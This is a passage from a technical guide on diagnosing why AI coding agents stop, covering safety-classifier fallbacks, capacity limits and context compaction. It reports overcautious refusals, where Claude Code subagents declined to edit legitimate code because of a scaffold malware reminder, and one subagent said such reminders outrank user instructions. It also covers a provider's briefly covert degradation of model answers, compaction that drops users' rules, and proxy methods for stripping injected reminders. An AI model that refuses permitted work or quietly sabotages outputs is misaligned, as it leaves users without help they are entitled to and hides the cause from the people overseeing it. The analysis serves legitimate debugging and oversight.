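| What happened | Stop reason | Attempts in the usage record | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered | Usually `end_turn` or `tool_use` | `message` for Fable 5, `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 | A fallback block with the category |
| Sticky routing sent the turn to Opus 4.8 | Usually `end_turn` or `tool_use` | `fallback_message` only | Opus 4.8 in the model field |
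| A classifier blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote a refusal | `end_turn` | `message`, then `fallback_message` | A fallback block, then text declining the task |
| Classifiers blocked the request on both models | `refusal` | `message`, then `fallback_message` | The last model's `stop_details` |
| A classifier blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was unavailable | `refusal` | `message` only | A model name in `recommended_model` |

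In the third outcome, a classifier block and a model refusal occur in the same turn. The refusal ends the run, but it comes from a model that received the request only because of the block.

#### When the fallback model has no capacity

The last row is the hardest to attribute because a capacity problem is recorded as a safety block. Suppose an operator runs fifty agents that review software, and many of them open the same security advisory within a few minutes. Classifiers block Fable 5 for each of these agents, and the API redirects the requests to Opus 4.8 until the account reaches its rate limit for that model. For the next agent, the API skips the fallback and returns Fable 5's original refusal. The scaffold treats every refusal as final, so it ends the run.

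The log for that agent contains status 200, the stop reason `refusal` and the category `cyber`. It has no 429 error, although an exhausted rate limit helped stop the run. An investigator who knows only the stop reason would correctly report a classifier block, and might wait for the provider to adjust the classifier. But the run would also have continued if capacity had been available on Opus 4.8, or if the scaffold had waited and retried the fallback.

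The `recommended_model` field in `stop_details` names a model to retry when the API has skipped the fallback, and is otherwise null or absent. It does not show whether the account had reached its limit or the servers were overloaded, so the operator should compare the time of the skipped fallback with its own traffic. Anthropic advises operators to count refusals and fallback-served responses separately and to set an alert on the gap between them. If the gap widens at busy hours, capacity is the more likely explanation.

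A similar refusal can come from a gap in the scaffold. The fallback setting applies to one request at a time. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and the code that continues after a tool call often build their own requests, which can omit the setting. Subagents also need the setting because they do not inherit it from the main agent. In these cases `recommended_model` is absent and the request has no fallback parameter, which is another reason to log exactly what the scaffold sent.

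### Why one block leads to more

Blocks repeat because the scaffold sends the whole conversation with every request, so the classifier rechecks the flagged text each time. Even a harmless message such as "continue" can then receive a `refusal`. In Anthropic's apps, a user who switches back to the original model after a fallback may likewise trigger another fallback.

In a log, this looks like a run of ordinary turns followed by a block on every turn, usually in one category. An investigator should compare the first blocked request with the last request that succeeded and look at what the scaffold added between them, which may be a user message, a file or tool output. If the block came partway through a reply, the model's new output may also have triggered it.

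Twenty blocks may all come from one paragraph in one file, so counting each as a separate cause would exaggerate the classifier's role. Fallback blocks can also repeat without a new cause. When sticky routing lapses after about an hour, the API may try the requested model again and trigger the same classifier, so a second fallback block at that point is not evidence of new flagged content.

### What OpenAI and Google report

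OpenAI also redirects some requests. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide to OpenAI's coding agent, distinguishes the model's own refusals from redirection by classifiers. The model is trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, while the classifiers monitor the conversation and redirect suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the API's request logs show which model responded, and the command-line version of Codex displays a notice. As with Anthropic's fallback, the investigator has to compare the model that answered with the model the scaffold requested.

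For some interventions, OpenAI creates a safety alert that the operator can retrieve separately from the response. It contains the request and response identifiers, the model, an error type and a reason, though the reason is null for requests under a zero-data-retention agreement. According to OpenAI, the alert's `request_paused` field shows whether the block was successfully registered but does not confirm that the response stopped, so the operator still needs to check the response itself.

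OpenAI says that users of the API and Codex may also see a message that a request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. If a scaffold has a short timeout, such a check could presumably end the run as a timeout, with no block recorded anywhere. Recent activity in the account, as well as the request itself, can affect whether the message appears. OpenAI can also temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews activity that has passed certain thresholds. Other runs under the same account may therefore have caused a halt.

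When a filter intervenes, Google's API returns one of the block or finish reasons listed in the earlier table of stop signals. A refusal in the model's own words would come with the finish reason `STOP`, so it would have to be identified from the reply's text.

### False positives

A classifier block is weak evidence that anyone asked for something harmful. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to catch some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company also launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

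The day after Fable 5's release, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and received an answer from the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). In July, NDTV Profit (2026) collected complaints from the social network X about questions on caterpillars, mitochondria and cancer research. One screenshot included a notice describing the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". These examples show that such errors happened, but they can't show how often, because frustrated users chose them.

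Anthropic's figures measure how often its classifiers trigger, not how often they are wrong. At the launch, Anthropic put the rate at less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but it can be much higher for particular kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which describes the difficulties of independent testers, gives a fallback rate of 100 per cent on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. An operator whose agents work on security or biology should measure its own rate.

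Billing gives a rough indication of which blocks are more often mistaken. Anthropic charges for blocks before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these were `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. `cyber` is not on that list, which suggests that a cyber block is more likely than the others to have stopped legitimate work, though Anthropic has not published the share of mistaken blocks in each category.

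The rates also change when Anthropic changes the classifiers. At the end of June, it added a cyber classifier that it expected to flag benign coding and debugging more often. In August, it revised the biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. "What is protein?" received a normal answer within days of its first fallback. If an investigator repeats a blocked request a month later and gets an answer, that does not refute the original finding, since the classifier may have changed.

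### The Claude Fable 5 episode

All of these methods require the provider to report its intervention. Briefly in June 2026, Anthropic had a policy of intervening without reporting it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document on the model's safety and capabilities. According to a passage of the card quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's systems would limit the model's effectiveness when they detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chip design. They would not notify the user or switch to another model. Anthropic named three possible methods: modifying the prompt; steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

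Anthropic had disclosed the policy but would not disclose which requests it affected. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The risk was negligible for most customers but could have been large for those few organisations. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30 per cent of their requests would have been affected. They may well have sent more than average, which would lower the share.

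Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" because it was underhand. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere. Understanding AI notes that others worried academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

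Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and for the secrecy. According to its revised *System Card* (2026), it wanted the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but they do little to stop the developers most willing to break them.

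In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release it quickly. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, it said, can be narrower and have very few false positives. This is a coherent argument about false positives, but it leaves out the harm to customers who get a poor answer and can't find out why.

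On the evening of 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The `frontier_llm` category comes from this change. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

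Under the original policy, an agent might have asked Fable 5 for help with a distributed training system, received a deliberately weakened answer, failed for an hour and given up. Every response in its log would have had status 200, an ordinary stop reason and Fable 5 in the model field, with no fallback block because there was no fallback. A complete record of the requests would not have helped, because the provider made its changes after the request left the scaffold. An investigator would have concluded that the model was not good enough for the task, though the safeguard may have contributed to the failure.

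A comparison with another model would not settle the question either. If the other model did better, Fable 5 might have been weakened, or it might have been worse at that task. Only the provider's records could show which explanation is right. Investigators should therefore write "the provider reported no intervention" instead of "no classifier intervened".

A milder form of this problem can occur with a model's own refusals. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Such a refusal does come from the model, so an investigator would be right to name the model as the layer that halted the agent. But the account flag may have contributed to the refusal, and the refusal alone would not reveal that.

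## Telling the model's own disposition from instructions it was given

A refusal in the model's own words may come from the model's disposition, a tendency from training to decline such requests whatever else the context contains. It may instead come from an instruction in the context, often one the user never saw. In both cases the model is the terminating layer and the stop signals look the same, but the causal layers differ and need different repairs.

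### Where the instructions come from

The most obvious source of such instructions is the operator's system prompt. If a shop uses the system prompt to forbid its support agent to discuss refunds, the agent will decline questions about them, and the customer can't tell whether the rule came from the shop or from the model's training.

Other instructions enter the context during the run. A tool description may contain a warning, and so may a skill, which is a file of directions for one kind of work that the model loads when needed. Claude Code also reads CLAUDE.md, a project file where a team keeps its standing rules. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a commentary article from Rentier Digital, gives the example of a rule never to commit code without tests, which could lead an agent to refuse to commit a typo fix in a README.

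The scaffold can also add instructions. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the message Claude Code sends the main agent after safeguards stop a subagent. The new message directs the main agent to retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, instead of doing the subagent's work itself. A main agent that then stops to report may be following this instruction, and the same model might have continued under an earlier version of Claude Code.

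A passage's position in the request does not show where it came from. When a scaffold adds a reminder to the output of a file read, the reminder appears inside the tool's result, although the tool did not produce it.

### Recovering the assembled context

The user's screen omits much of the text the model receives, so the investigator needs the request as the scaffold sent it. Claude Code's `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` setting logs the full body of each API request and response, but only helps if someone switched it on before the run. Claude Code added the setting in version 2.1.111 on 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026).

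Otherwise, the investigator can rerun the task through a proxy, a program that sits between the scaffold and the provider and records the traffic. This can alter the context slightly, so the captured prompt may not be identical to the one in the original run. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that two developers found that Claude Code added a hidden signal to its system prompt when a setting directed its requests to an address outside Anthropic. The security company Penligent describes the signal as a different apostrophe in "Today's" and slashes instead of hyphens in the date. An Anthropic engineer called it an experiment, begun in March 2026, to detect unauthorised resale and protect against distillation (training another model on Claude's output), and expected it to be removed in a release on 1 July. Such small changes are unlikely to cause a refusal.

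Subagents need to be checked separately because each has its own context. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026) explains that the event stream from unattended runs used to contain only the final result a subagent returned to its parent. Version 2.1.211 added a flag, `--forward-subagent-text`, that includes the subagent's messages and reasoning. The flag adds only outputs, so a reminder in the subagent's input will not appear in the stream unless the subagent repeats it.

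An investigator can also search the scaffold's program file for a suspicious sentence. A commenter on Hacker News links to a public site that compares Claude Code's system prompt across versions. Both methods show what the scaffold could have inserted, but not whether it was inserted in a particular run.

Once the full request is available, the investigator should identify who wrote each passage and look for any that would forbid the next step if the model took it literally. Comparing the request with one from a similar run that continued also helps, because an instruction that appears in both cannot by itself explain why only one of them halted.

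### What the model's explanation is worth

Asking the model why it stopped takes little effort, and the answer may point to a passage that the investigator would have missed. The answer doesn't prove the cause, because the model generates it like any other text, from whatever its context contains at the time. A prohibition in the context gives the model a plausible explanation to offer, whether or not it caused the halt. The model may also cite a rule that does not exist.

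Sometimes the model has lost the reasoning that preceded the stop. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 between 26 March and 10 April 2026. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code deleted the model's older reasoning on every later turn instead of only once, as intended. Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". If a user in such a session had asked about an earlier refusal, the model would have had to reconstruct its reasons from its visible actions.

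The investigator should first check whether the cited instruction is in the captured request. If it is missing, the explanation is wrong or at least misquotes its source. Even if the instruction is there, the investigator has to find out whether the run continues without it.

### The malware reminder in Claude Code

In April 2026, a user of Claude Code 2.1.111 reported in GitHub issue 49363 that subagents were refusing to edit a legitimate open-source project. Five subagents had worked in parallel on one proposed change. Rentier Digital reports that three refused and two finished the work.

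The scaffold had appended a reminder about malware to the result of every file read. According to the text reproduced in a comment in the Hacker News discussion of the issue, the model should consider whether the file is malware and may analyse what the code does, but "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Anthropic presumably meant the prohibition to apply only to malware, but the text does not include that condition, so read literally it allows the model to analyse and report on any file but not to improve one.

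Rentier Digital prints a different wording, also presented as verbatim, in which one sentence does contain an "if". According to Rentier Digital, developers had obtained the text from proxies, from logs and by getting subagents to recite their context. Recitation is the least reliable of these methods. Because the explanation depends on a missing condition, the exact wording matters, and an investigator should use the request body from the affected version.

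#### The earlier fix and Anthropic's response

The issue describes the fault as a regression, the return of a problem that Anthropic had already fixed. A commenter on Hacker News says that Anthropic closed the earlier issue in February as fixed in version 2.1.92, but that the reminder was still in the program file of version 2.1.111.

The February date can't be right for that version. *Inside Claude Code*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, dates version 2.1.88 to 30 March, and Anthropic released version 2.1.101 on 10 April, so version 2.1.92 must have come out between those dates, less than three weeks before the version in the issue. Anthropic may have left the reminder in the program file and changed only when the scaffold inserts it, so its presence there doesn't prove that the fix failed. The subagents' refusals are better evidence that the scaffold still inserted it in at least some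 runs.

The closest thing to a reply from Anthropic is one line in its release notes for version 2.1.117, reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, which lists a fix for "subagents running a different model than the main agent incorrectly flagging file reads with ...". The line does not mention issue 49363, and the fix would cover that case only if the subagents ran a different model from the main agent.

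The complaints continued in late April. In Hacker News' *Regression*, a user of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, said that agents examined a file, concluded that it was not malware, and then quit because they still read the reminder as forbidding them to write code. If this account is accurate, a mistaken suspicion of malware did not cause those halts.

#### What the evidence supports

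The reminder probably helped cause the three refusals. The subagents wrote reports, which its text allows, and declined to edit, which it forbids. According to Rentier Digital, one of them told its parent agent that "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules". This is only the model's stated reason, but the scaffold was inserting the text it refers to.

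The report does not include a run without the reminder, so it cannot show that the three subagents would otherwise have continued. It also cannot explain why the other two finished. They read files as well and presumably received the same reminder, so the reminder was not enough to stop every subagent. But the subagents read different files, and some files may have looked more suspicious. Alternatively, some subagents may have read more files and accumulated more copies of the reminder, or the outcomes may have differed by chance. Rentier Digital calls the refusals "deterministic" given the context length and reading order, but cites no repeated runs to support this.

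Comparing the agent's behaviour before and after the update would also not show whether the model or its instructions caused the refusal. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Claude Code 2.1.111, and added an instruction about brevity to Claude Code's system prompt. Any of these changes could explain why a user's agent worked on 15 April and refused on 17 April.

### Comparisons that separate the sources

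An investigator can separate the reminder's effect from the model's disposition by replaying the task several times under each of the following changes. The files, the task and the order of reads should stay the same as far as possible.

| Change | If the halts stop | If the halts continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reminder | The reminder contributed, through its meaning or its mere presence | The model's disposition or another instruction is enough to cause them |
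| Replace it with inert text of equal length | The reminder's meaning contributed | Added text of any kind may be causing them, or the reminder may be irrelevant |
| Add an explicit condition, so that it forbids only edits to malware | The missing condition contributed | The mention of malware may be enough, or the cause lies elsewhere |
| Keep the reminder and change the model | Something about the first model contributed | The reminder may halt both models, or both may share another cause |

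The comparison with inert text is necessary because deleting a reminder also shortens the context and removes an interruption after every file read. The inert text should have the same number of tokens as the reminder and appear in the same places with the same formatting. A neutral note about how the tool numbers lines would work, but a sentence encouraging the model to edit would add a new instruction.

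The change has to apply to every copy of the reminder, and the replay should start before the first file read. If it starts just before the refusal, the context will still contain the model's earlier remarks about malware, which may be enough to cause another refusal.

A Hacker News commenter proposed removing the text by replacing it with an empty string in the program file or filtering it out with a proxy, but did not report testing either method. Claude Code's `--safe-mode`, which Anthropic added in June, disables project files, plugins, skills, hooks and external tool servers. If a halt disappears in this mode, one of those customisations probably contributed. If it persists, they are less likely to be responsible, but the scaffold's built-in text could still be the cause because the mode is not designed to remove it.

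Changing only the model is hard because the scaffold may change the prompt at the same time. Since 28 May 2026, Claude Code has used a shorter system prompt by default for some models but not for Opus 4.7 and earlier. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 therefore changes both the model and its instructions. The fix in version 2.1.117 suggests that the malware warning may also have depended on which model was running. The default amount of reasoning can also differ between models. In April, Anthropic set it one level higher for Opus 4.7 than for its other models.

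The investigator can avoid these differences by resending a logged request with only the model name changed, provided both models accept the same settings. This tests only the next reply. To test a whole run, the investigator needs a scaffold that keeps the prompt and settings fixed, and should compare the captured requests to confirm that it did.

Anthropic used the same removal method when it investigated the brevity instruction from 16 April, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

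That evaluation measured performance, not refusals, so it can't be used to estimate how often a system prompt makes an agent decline. It does show that one sentence can have an effect that weeks of testing miss. Anthropic also says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing one line at a time may not reveal all of their combined effects.

### When an instruction halts one model and not another

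Suppose the reminder stops Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 continues when the reminder is absent. The halt then requires both the reminder and the newer model. To establish this, an investigator has to run all four combinations. Let $h(t,m)$ be the share of runs that halt with text $t$ and model $m$, where $R$ is the reminder and $N$ is inert text. The effect of the combination beyond the separate effects is

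$$I = h(R,4.7) - h(N,4.7) - h(R,4.6) + h(N,4.6).$$

If the reminder raises the halt rate equally for both models, $I$ is zero. If instead 60 per cent of runs halt with the reminder and Opus 4.7, and none halt in the other three combinations, $I$ is 0.6. In that case, either replacing the reminder or changing the model prevents all the halts. The two effects can't be added as separate shares of the blame, because they would total 120 percentage points when only 60 per cent of runs halted.

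One defensible choice is to attribute such a halt to the instruction text. A commenter on Hacker News points out that the reminder contains no "if", so a model that refuses to edit is following it. Operators often want instructions followed exactly, and an author who wants an exception can write one. Fixing the wording is also easy and prevents the same halt in any other model that might read the text literally.

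Attributing the halt to the model is also defensible. A coding agent that may not edit any file it has read is nearly useless, so a competent reader would infer that the prohibition covers only malware. If Opus 4.6 makes that inference from the same words, the difference in behaviour is due to Opus 4.7. Another commenter calls the refusal a "reading comprehension fail on the part of Claude", but also criticises Anthropic for giving the model such a test every time it reads a file.

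Whether to attribute the halt to the instruction or the model depends on what the finding is for. A scaffold developer who has to support several models should attribute it to the instruction, since rewording it may fix the problem for all of them. Someone choosing between models should attribute it to the model, because it may misread other ambiguous instructions in the same way. The finding should state both conditions, for example "Opus 4.7 refused with this reminder, but continued when the reminder had an explicit condition, and Opus 4.6 continued with the original". In Claude Code's case, Anthropic wrote the reminder and trained the model, so it is responsible either way.

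The April refusals may have been such a case. Rentier Digital argues that they were, though it acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed its explanation. It says older models supplied the missing condition, whereas Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally. Anthropic advertised the more literal instruction-following, as the trade site i-SCOOP also reports. Rentier Digital cites a user who captured 10,040 of the reminders in 32 days, which suggests that most of them did not end a run.

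The earlier issue is evidence against the simplest version of this account, because Anthropic's fix in version 2.1.92 came before the release of Opus 4.7. If the earlier issue concerned the same refusals, as the word "regression" implies, the reminder had already halted an older model. Opus 4.7 may have made the problem more common, but not every halt can have depended on it.

Bolt, a service for building software with AI, reported a similar problem in which Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign" and then paused or failed to finish. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and advised users to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet, which was sensible for users who could change the model but not the scaffold. Bolt later deployed its own fix, which presumably changed something around the model, since Bolt could not retrain Opus 4.7. Bolt did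 not disclose on its status page whether the context contained a malware reminder. If there was a reminder, these halts may have had the same joint cause as those in Claude Code, but without one they would be better evidence of a disposition in Opus 4.7 itself.

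## Telling a model that gives up from limits, lost context and infrastructure faults

An agent may work normally for an hour and then stop with the task half done, without refusing anything. Sometimes the model gave up, but the cause may also be a limit in the scaffold, a summary that left out the task, or an overloaded server.

### Caps and loop detectors

A cap on turns, cost or time ends the run once reached, whatever the agent is doing. The log typically shows a productive run that breaks off after a tool call, as in the earlier package server example.

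A time cap is easier to misread because it may be enforced outside the scaffold. If the program that launched the agent kills it after 30 minutes, the scaffold writes no final record and the halt looks like a crash. If several halted runs all lasted almost exactly 30 minutes, a timer probably ended them, since crashes and models giving up would usually happen at different times.

The amount of finished work is a poor guide to how a run ended. In the ClawMark experiment described earlier, Kimi K2.7 reached valid completion in 53.25 per cent of its attempts under the DeepAgents scaffold. The other attempts ended abnormally or returned nothing the benchmark could use as a normal result, but Zhang and colleagues found that they contributed 17.43 points of the mean score of 58.65.

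A loop detector is a rule that watches for repetition or lack of progress. Some detectors end the run, while others insert a warning into the context. Repetition alone doesn't show that an agent is stuck, because an agent that checks a slow build every minute makes the same call repeatedly. Bi and colleagues' failure categories define a step loop as repeating earlier steps "without justification", which a simple rule can't assess.

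*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. A detector called AgentGuard warned the agent when a page had not changed. In one task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In a later task, the agent was selecting product options, which is progress but leaves the page unchanged. The same warning appeared, and the agent left the page and lost its selections.

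To judge whether a detector was right to stop a run, the investigator should compare the results of the repeated calls as well as the calls themselves. If the results show a build going from 40 to 60 per cent complete, the detector misfired. If every result was identical, the model was probably stuck, and removing the detector might only have let the run continue to its turn limit.

A run can still recover after a correct diagnosis. Ji and colleagues took 200 points at which their monitor, Sentry, had detected a loop, a stall or poorly grounded reasoning, and continued the agent from each with and without the monitor's guidance. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5 per cent of cases with guidance and 33.5 per cent without it, so a detector that ended every such run would have stopped some that were about to recover. Sentry's own verifier judged these recoveries, but it agreed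 with human annotators in about 82 per cent of the cases they checked.

### Replies that end before the work does

Some halts occur because the scaffold treats an unfinished reply as final. For example, if it doesn't send a reply that ended in `pause_turn` back to the model, the user sees only the beginning of a research task and assumes that the model gave up. Checking the last stop reason is enough to correct this, because it would have been `end_turn` if the model had chosen to finish.

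A scaffold that handles pauses can still run out of attempts. Example code in an older edition of Anthropic's documentation continues a paused reply up to three times, then returns whatever it has. A fourth consecutive pause would therefore end the run. The scaffold's limit would have caused the halt, though the exit status might not mention it.

A reply can also reach its length limit inside a tool call, most likely when the call writes a long file, since the call includes the file's full text. The scaffold then receives an incomplete JSON object and may record a parsing error, as if the model had written a malformed call. A classifier block in mid-stream or a dropped connection can leave a similar fragment, but the three can be told apart by the stop reason, which is usually missing after a dropped connection. If the scaffold retries with the same length limit, the next call may break off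 too, and the parsing errors then repeat until the run reaches its turn limit.

### A full context window

If the context window fills while the model is writing, the reply breaks off as it would at the length limit, but the stop reason is `model_context_window_exceeded`. Anthropic returns this value by default only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and newer models. For older models, the developer had to request it with a special header, so its absence from an old log doesn't prove that the window wasn't full.

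A scaffold may also measure the context and stop before sending a request that would not fit, as the control configuration in Lewis's experiment did. The provider then has no record of the problem. The investigator can still find it by plotting the input tokens of each request. The counts will climb towards the window's size until the requests end.

Most coding agents try to compact the conversation before it fills the context window, typically at 90 to 95 per cent, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that compacts at about half of the available context and ends the session when it does, leaving the old transcript intact. Someone reading that transcript could mistake the compaction for a halt unless they look for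 a later session that continues the work.

### What compaction can remove

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents build each compaction summary on the previous one. If a summary omits something, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent finds it again elsewhere.

Coding agents can often continue a task after losing the earlier conversation, because their work is on disk. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents could finish a task from a late point in a run without that conversation. On coding tasks, they succeeded in 71.9 per cent of cases with only the partly edited repository and in 86.1 per cent when they also had a summary. On search tasks, they succeeded in 7.4 per cent of cases without a summary and 34.6 per cent with one.

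The user's instructions are harder to recover because they usually exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues studied how compaction loses them on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier study, COMPINT, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction about 17 per cent of the time.

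These figures concern rules, and an agent that loses a prohibition is more likely to do too much than to halt. Losing an authorization makes a halt more likely. Suppose the system prompt forbids changes to the production database without permission, and the user gives that permission in the first message. If the summary omits it, the agent will stop at the database step and ask. The log will contain a question and an `end_turn`, and the user, who has already answered, will think the model overcautious. The model is the terminating layer, but keeping the permission in the summary would probably have let the run continue. How often this happens is unknown, because neither study counted lost permissions separately.

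Scaffolds differ in what they keep when they compact the context. In the OpenCode configuration that Salle and colleagues used, the system prompt returns after every compaction, but the first user message is lost unless the summary restates it. Mistral Vibe, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, inserts the user's earlier messages next to the summary. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a setting in Inspect that tries the provider's compaction service first and falls back to a summary, so the investigator may also have to find out which method ran.

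A compaction event shortly before a halt is weak evidence by itself that lost context caused the halt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a context label to a failure only when the preserved trace supports it. For a suspected lost permission, the trace would need to show that the permission was in a request before the compaction, that it was missing from the next request, and that the agent stopped because it was missing.

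Many compactions seem to do little damage. Salle and colleagues varied OpenCode's compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. These scores include only runs that produced a valid submission. A run that halted with nothing to submit would not lower them, so stable scores can't rule out an effect on halts.

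Compaction can also end a run indirectly, by using up its turns. *CliffCompaction* (2026) tested several methods with Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent averaged 36.71 steps per task with its full context. Three methods that either discard old material outright or combine a summary with discarding tool outputs each added more than four steps, almost all spent rereading files. Plain summarization added only 1.26 steps. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) notes more generally that recovery steps consume the remaining budget even when the agent eventually succeeds. When a run reaches its turn limit, the investigator should therefore check whether the agent spent its last turns repeating work it had done before a compaction.

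### Continuing from 590 compaction boundaries

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how a summary affects an agent's next actions. They used MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summarizer on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through code. At each of 590 compaction boundaries, they restored the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions, once from the context just before compaction and once from a context containing the new summary and the most recent turn.

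They ran each context five times at first compactions and three times at later ones, for a total of 4,640 continuations. At a later compaction, the "before" context already contains the previous summary followed by the new events in full, so the comparison measures the effect of the newest summary and leaves out damage from earlier ones.

Min and colleagues counted blocked actions, which the environment rejected with an error, and actions that repeated an earlier call. At the first action after the boundary, the new summary added 10.8 blocked actions and 3.1 repeated calls per 100 continuations. The increase in repeated calls grew at the second action and remained positive through the fifth.

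Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) reanalysed the published data in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* Over the first three actions, the summary added an average of 0.35 blocked or repeated actions, and the number rose at 344 of the 590 boundaries. In one example, the agent was working through a list of payment requests. When given the full history, it moved on in all five continuations without an error or a repeated call in its first three actions. When given the summary, in four of five continuations it tried to use variables that the summary described but the environment did not recognize, and then fetched the first page of requests again.

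None of this measures halts. Blocked and repeated actions could lead to one by using up turns or prompting the model to give up, but five actions are too few to find out. In a separate test in the same study, Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next action at the final decision of runs that had included compaction, ten times from each of several contexts. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the run in 44.6 per cent of samples when it had the summary and in 66.6 per cent when it had the full history. In this setting, compaction made the agent less likely to stop when its work was over. In deployment, this would tend to appear as a run that reaches its turn limit.

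The effect may not be the same size in deployed agents either. The 590 boundaries come from one model and one benchmark, with a window of 4,096 tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The estimates for individual boundaries are also noisy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split each boundary's continuations into two halves, the correlation between the halves' results was only 0.40. The agent's behaviour before a boundary predicted harm only weakly, so an investigator can't tell from the earlier transcript whether a particular compaction was likely to be harmful.

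The study suggests that a repair might lie in the compaction prompt, the scaffold's instructions for writing the summary. Min and colleagues also ran a second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, on 168 AppWorld tasks. It solved 82.7 per cent without compaction, 46.1 per cent with the compaction prompt of the open-source agent OpenClaw, and 84.5 per cent with a prompt they had optimized on MiniMax-M3. The model and the context window were the same under both prompts, so the wording of the prompt probably explains most of the difference.

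### Exhausted retries and slow tools

A rate limit or an overloaded server normally only delays a run, because the scaffold waits and tries again. The run ends if the fault outlasts the retries. Suppose a scaffold makes five attempts and doubles its wait each time, starting at one second. Its four waits add up to 15 seconds, which may be enough for a brief overload but not for a rate limit that takes a minute to clear.

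In the log, such a halt appears as a series of failed requests after the last successful response, with growing gaps between them. The user sees only the text of the last successful reply. Other runs can help identify the cause. If ten agents under one account stopped within the same minute, their combined traffic may have exhausted the account's limit, though the failure would look isolated in each log. Retrying over a longer period or raising the limit could fix the problem.

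Tool faults are harder to recognize because the model describes them in its own words, as in the earlier repository example. A temporary delay can sound like a permanent lack of permission, and a program that searches transcripts for phrases such as "I can't" may count the message as a refusal. The tool result just before the message usually shows the actual cause.

That result may contain an error that the model caused. Bi and colleagues distinguish an "invocation issue", where the agent calls a tool incorrectly, from an "execution failure", where the tool hits an error while running. The investigator can repeat the logged call with the same arguments, using a copy of the environment if the call changes anything. If the call now succeeds, the original fault was probably temporary. If the tool rejects an argument again, the call was wrong, though a misleading tool description may have contributed.

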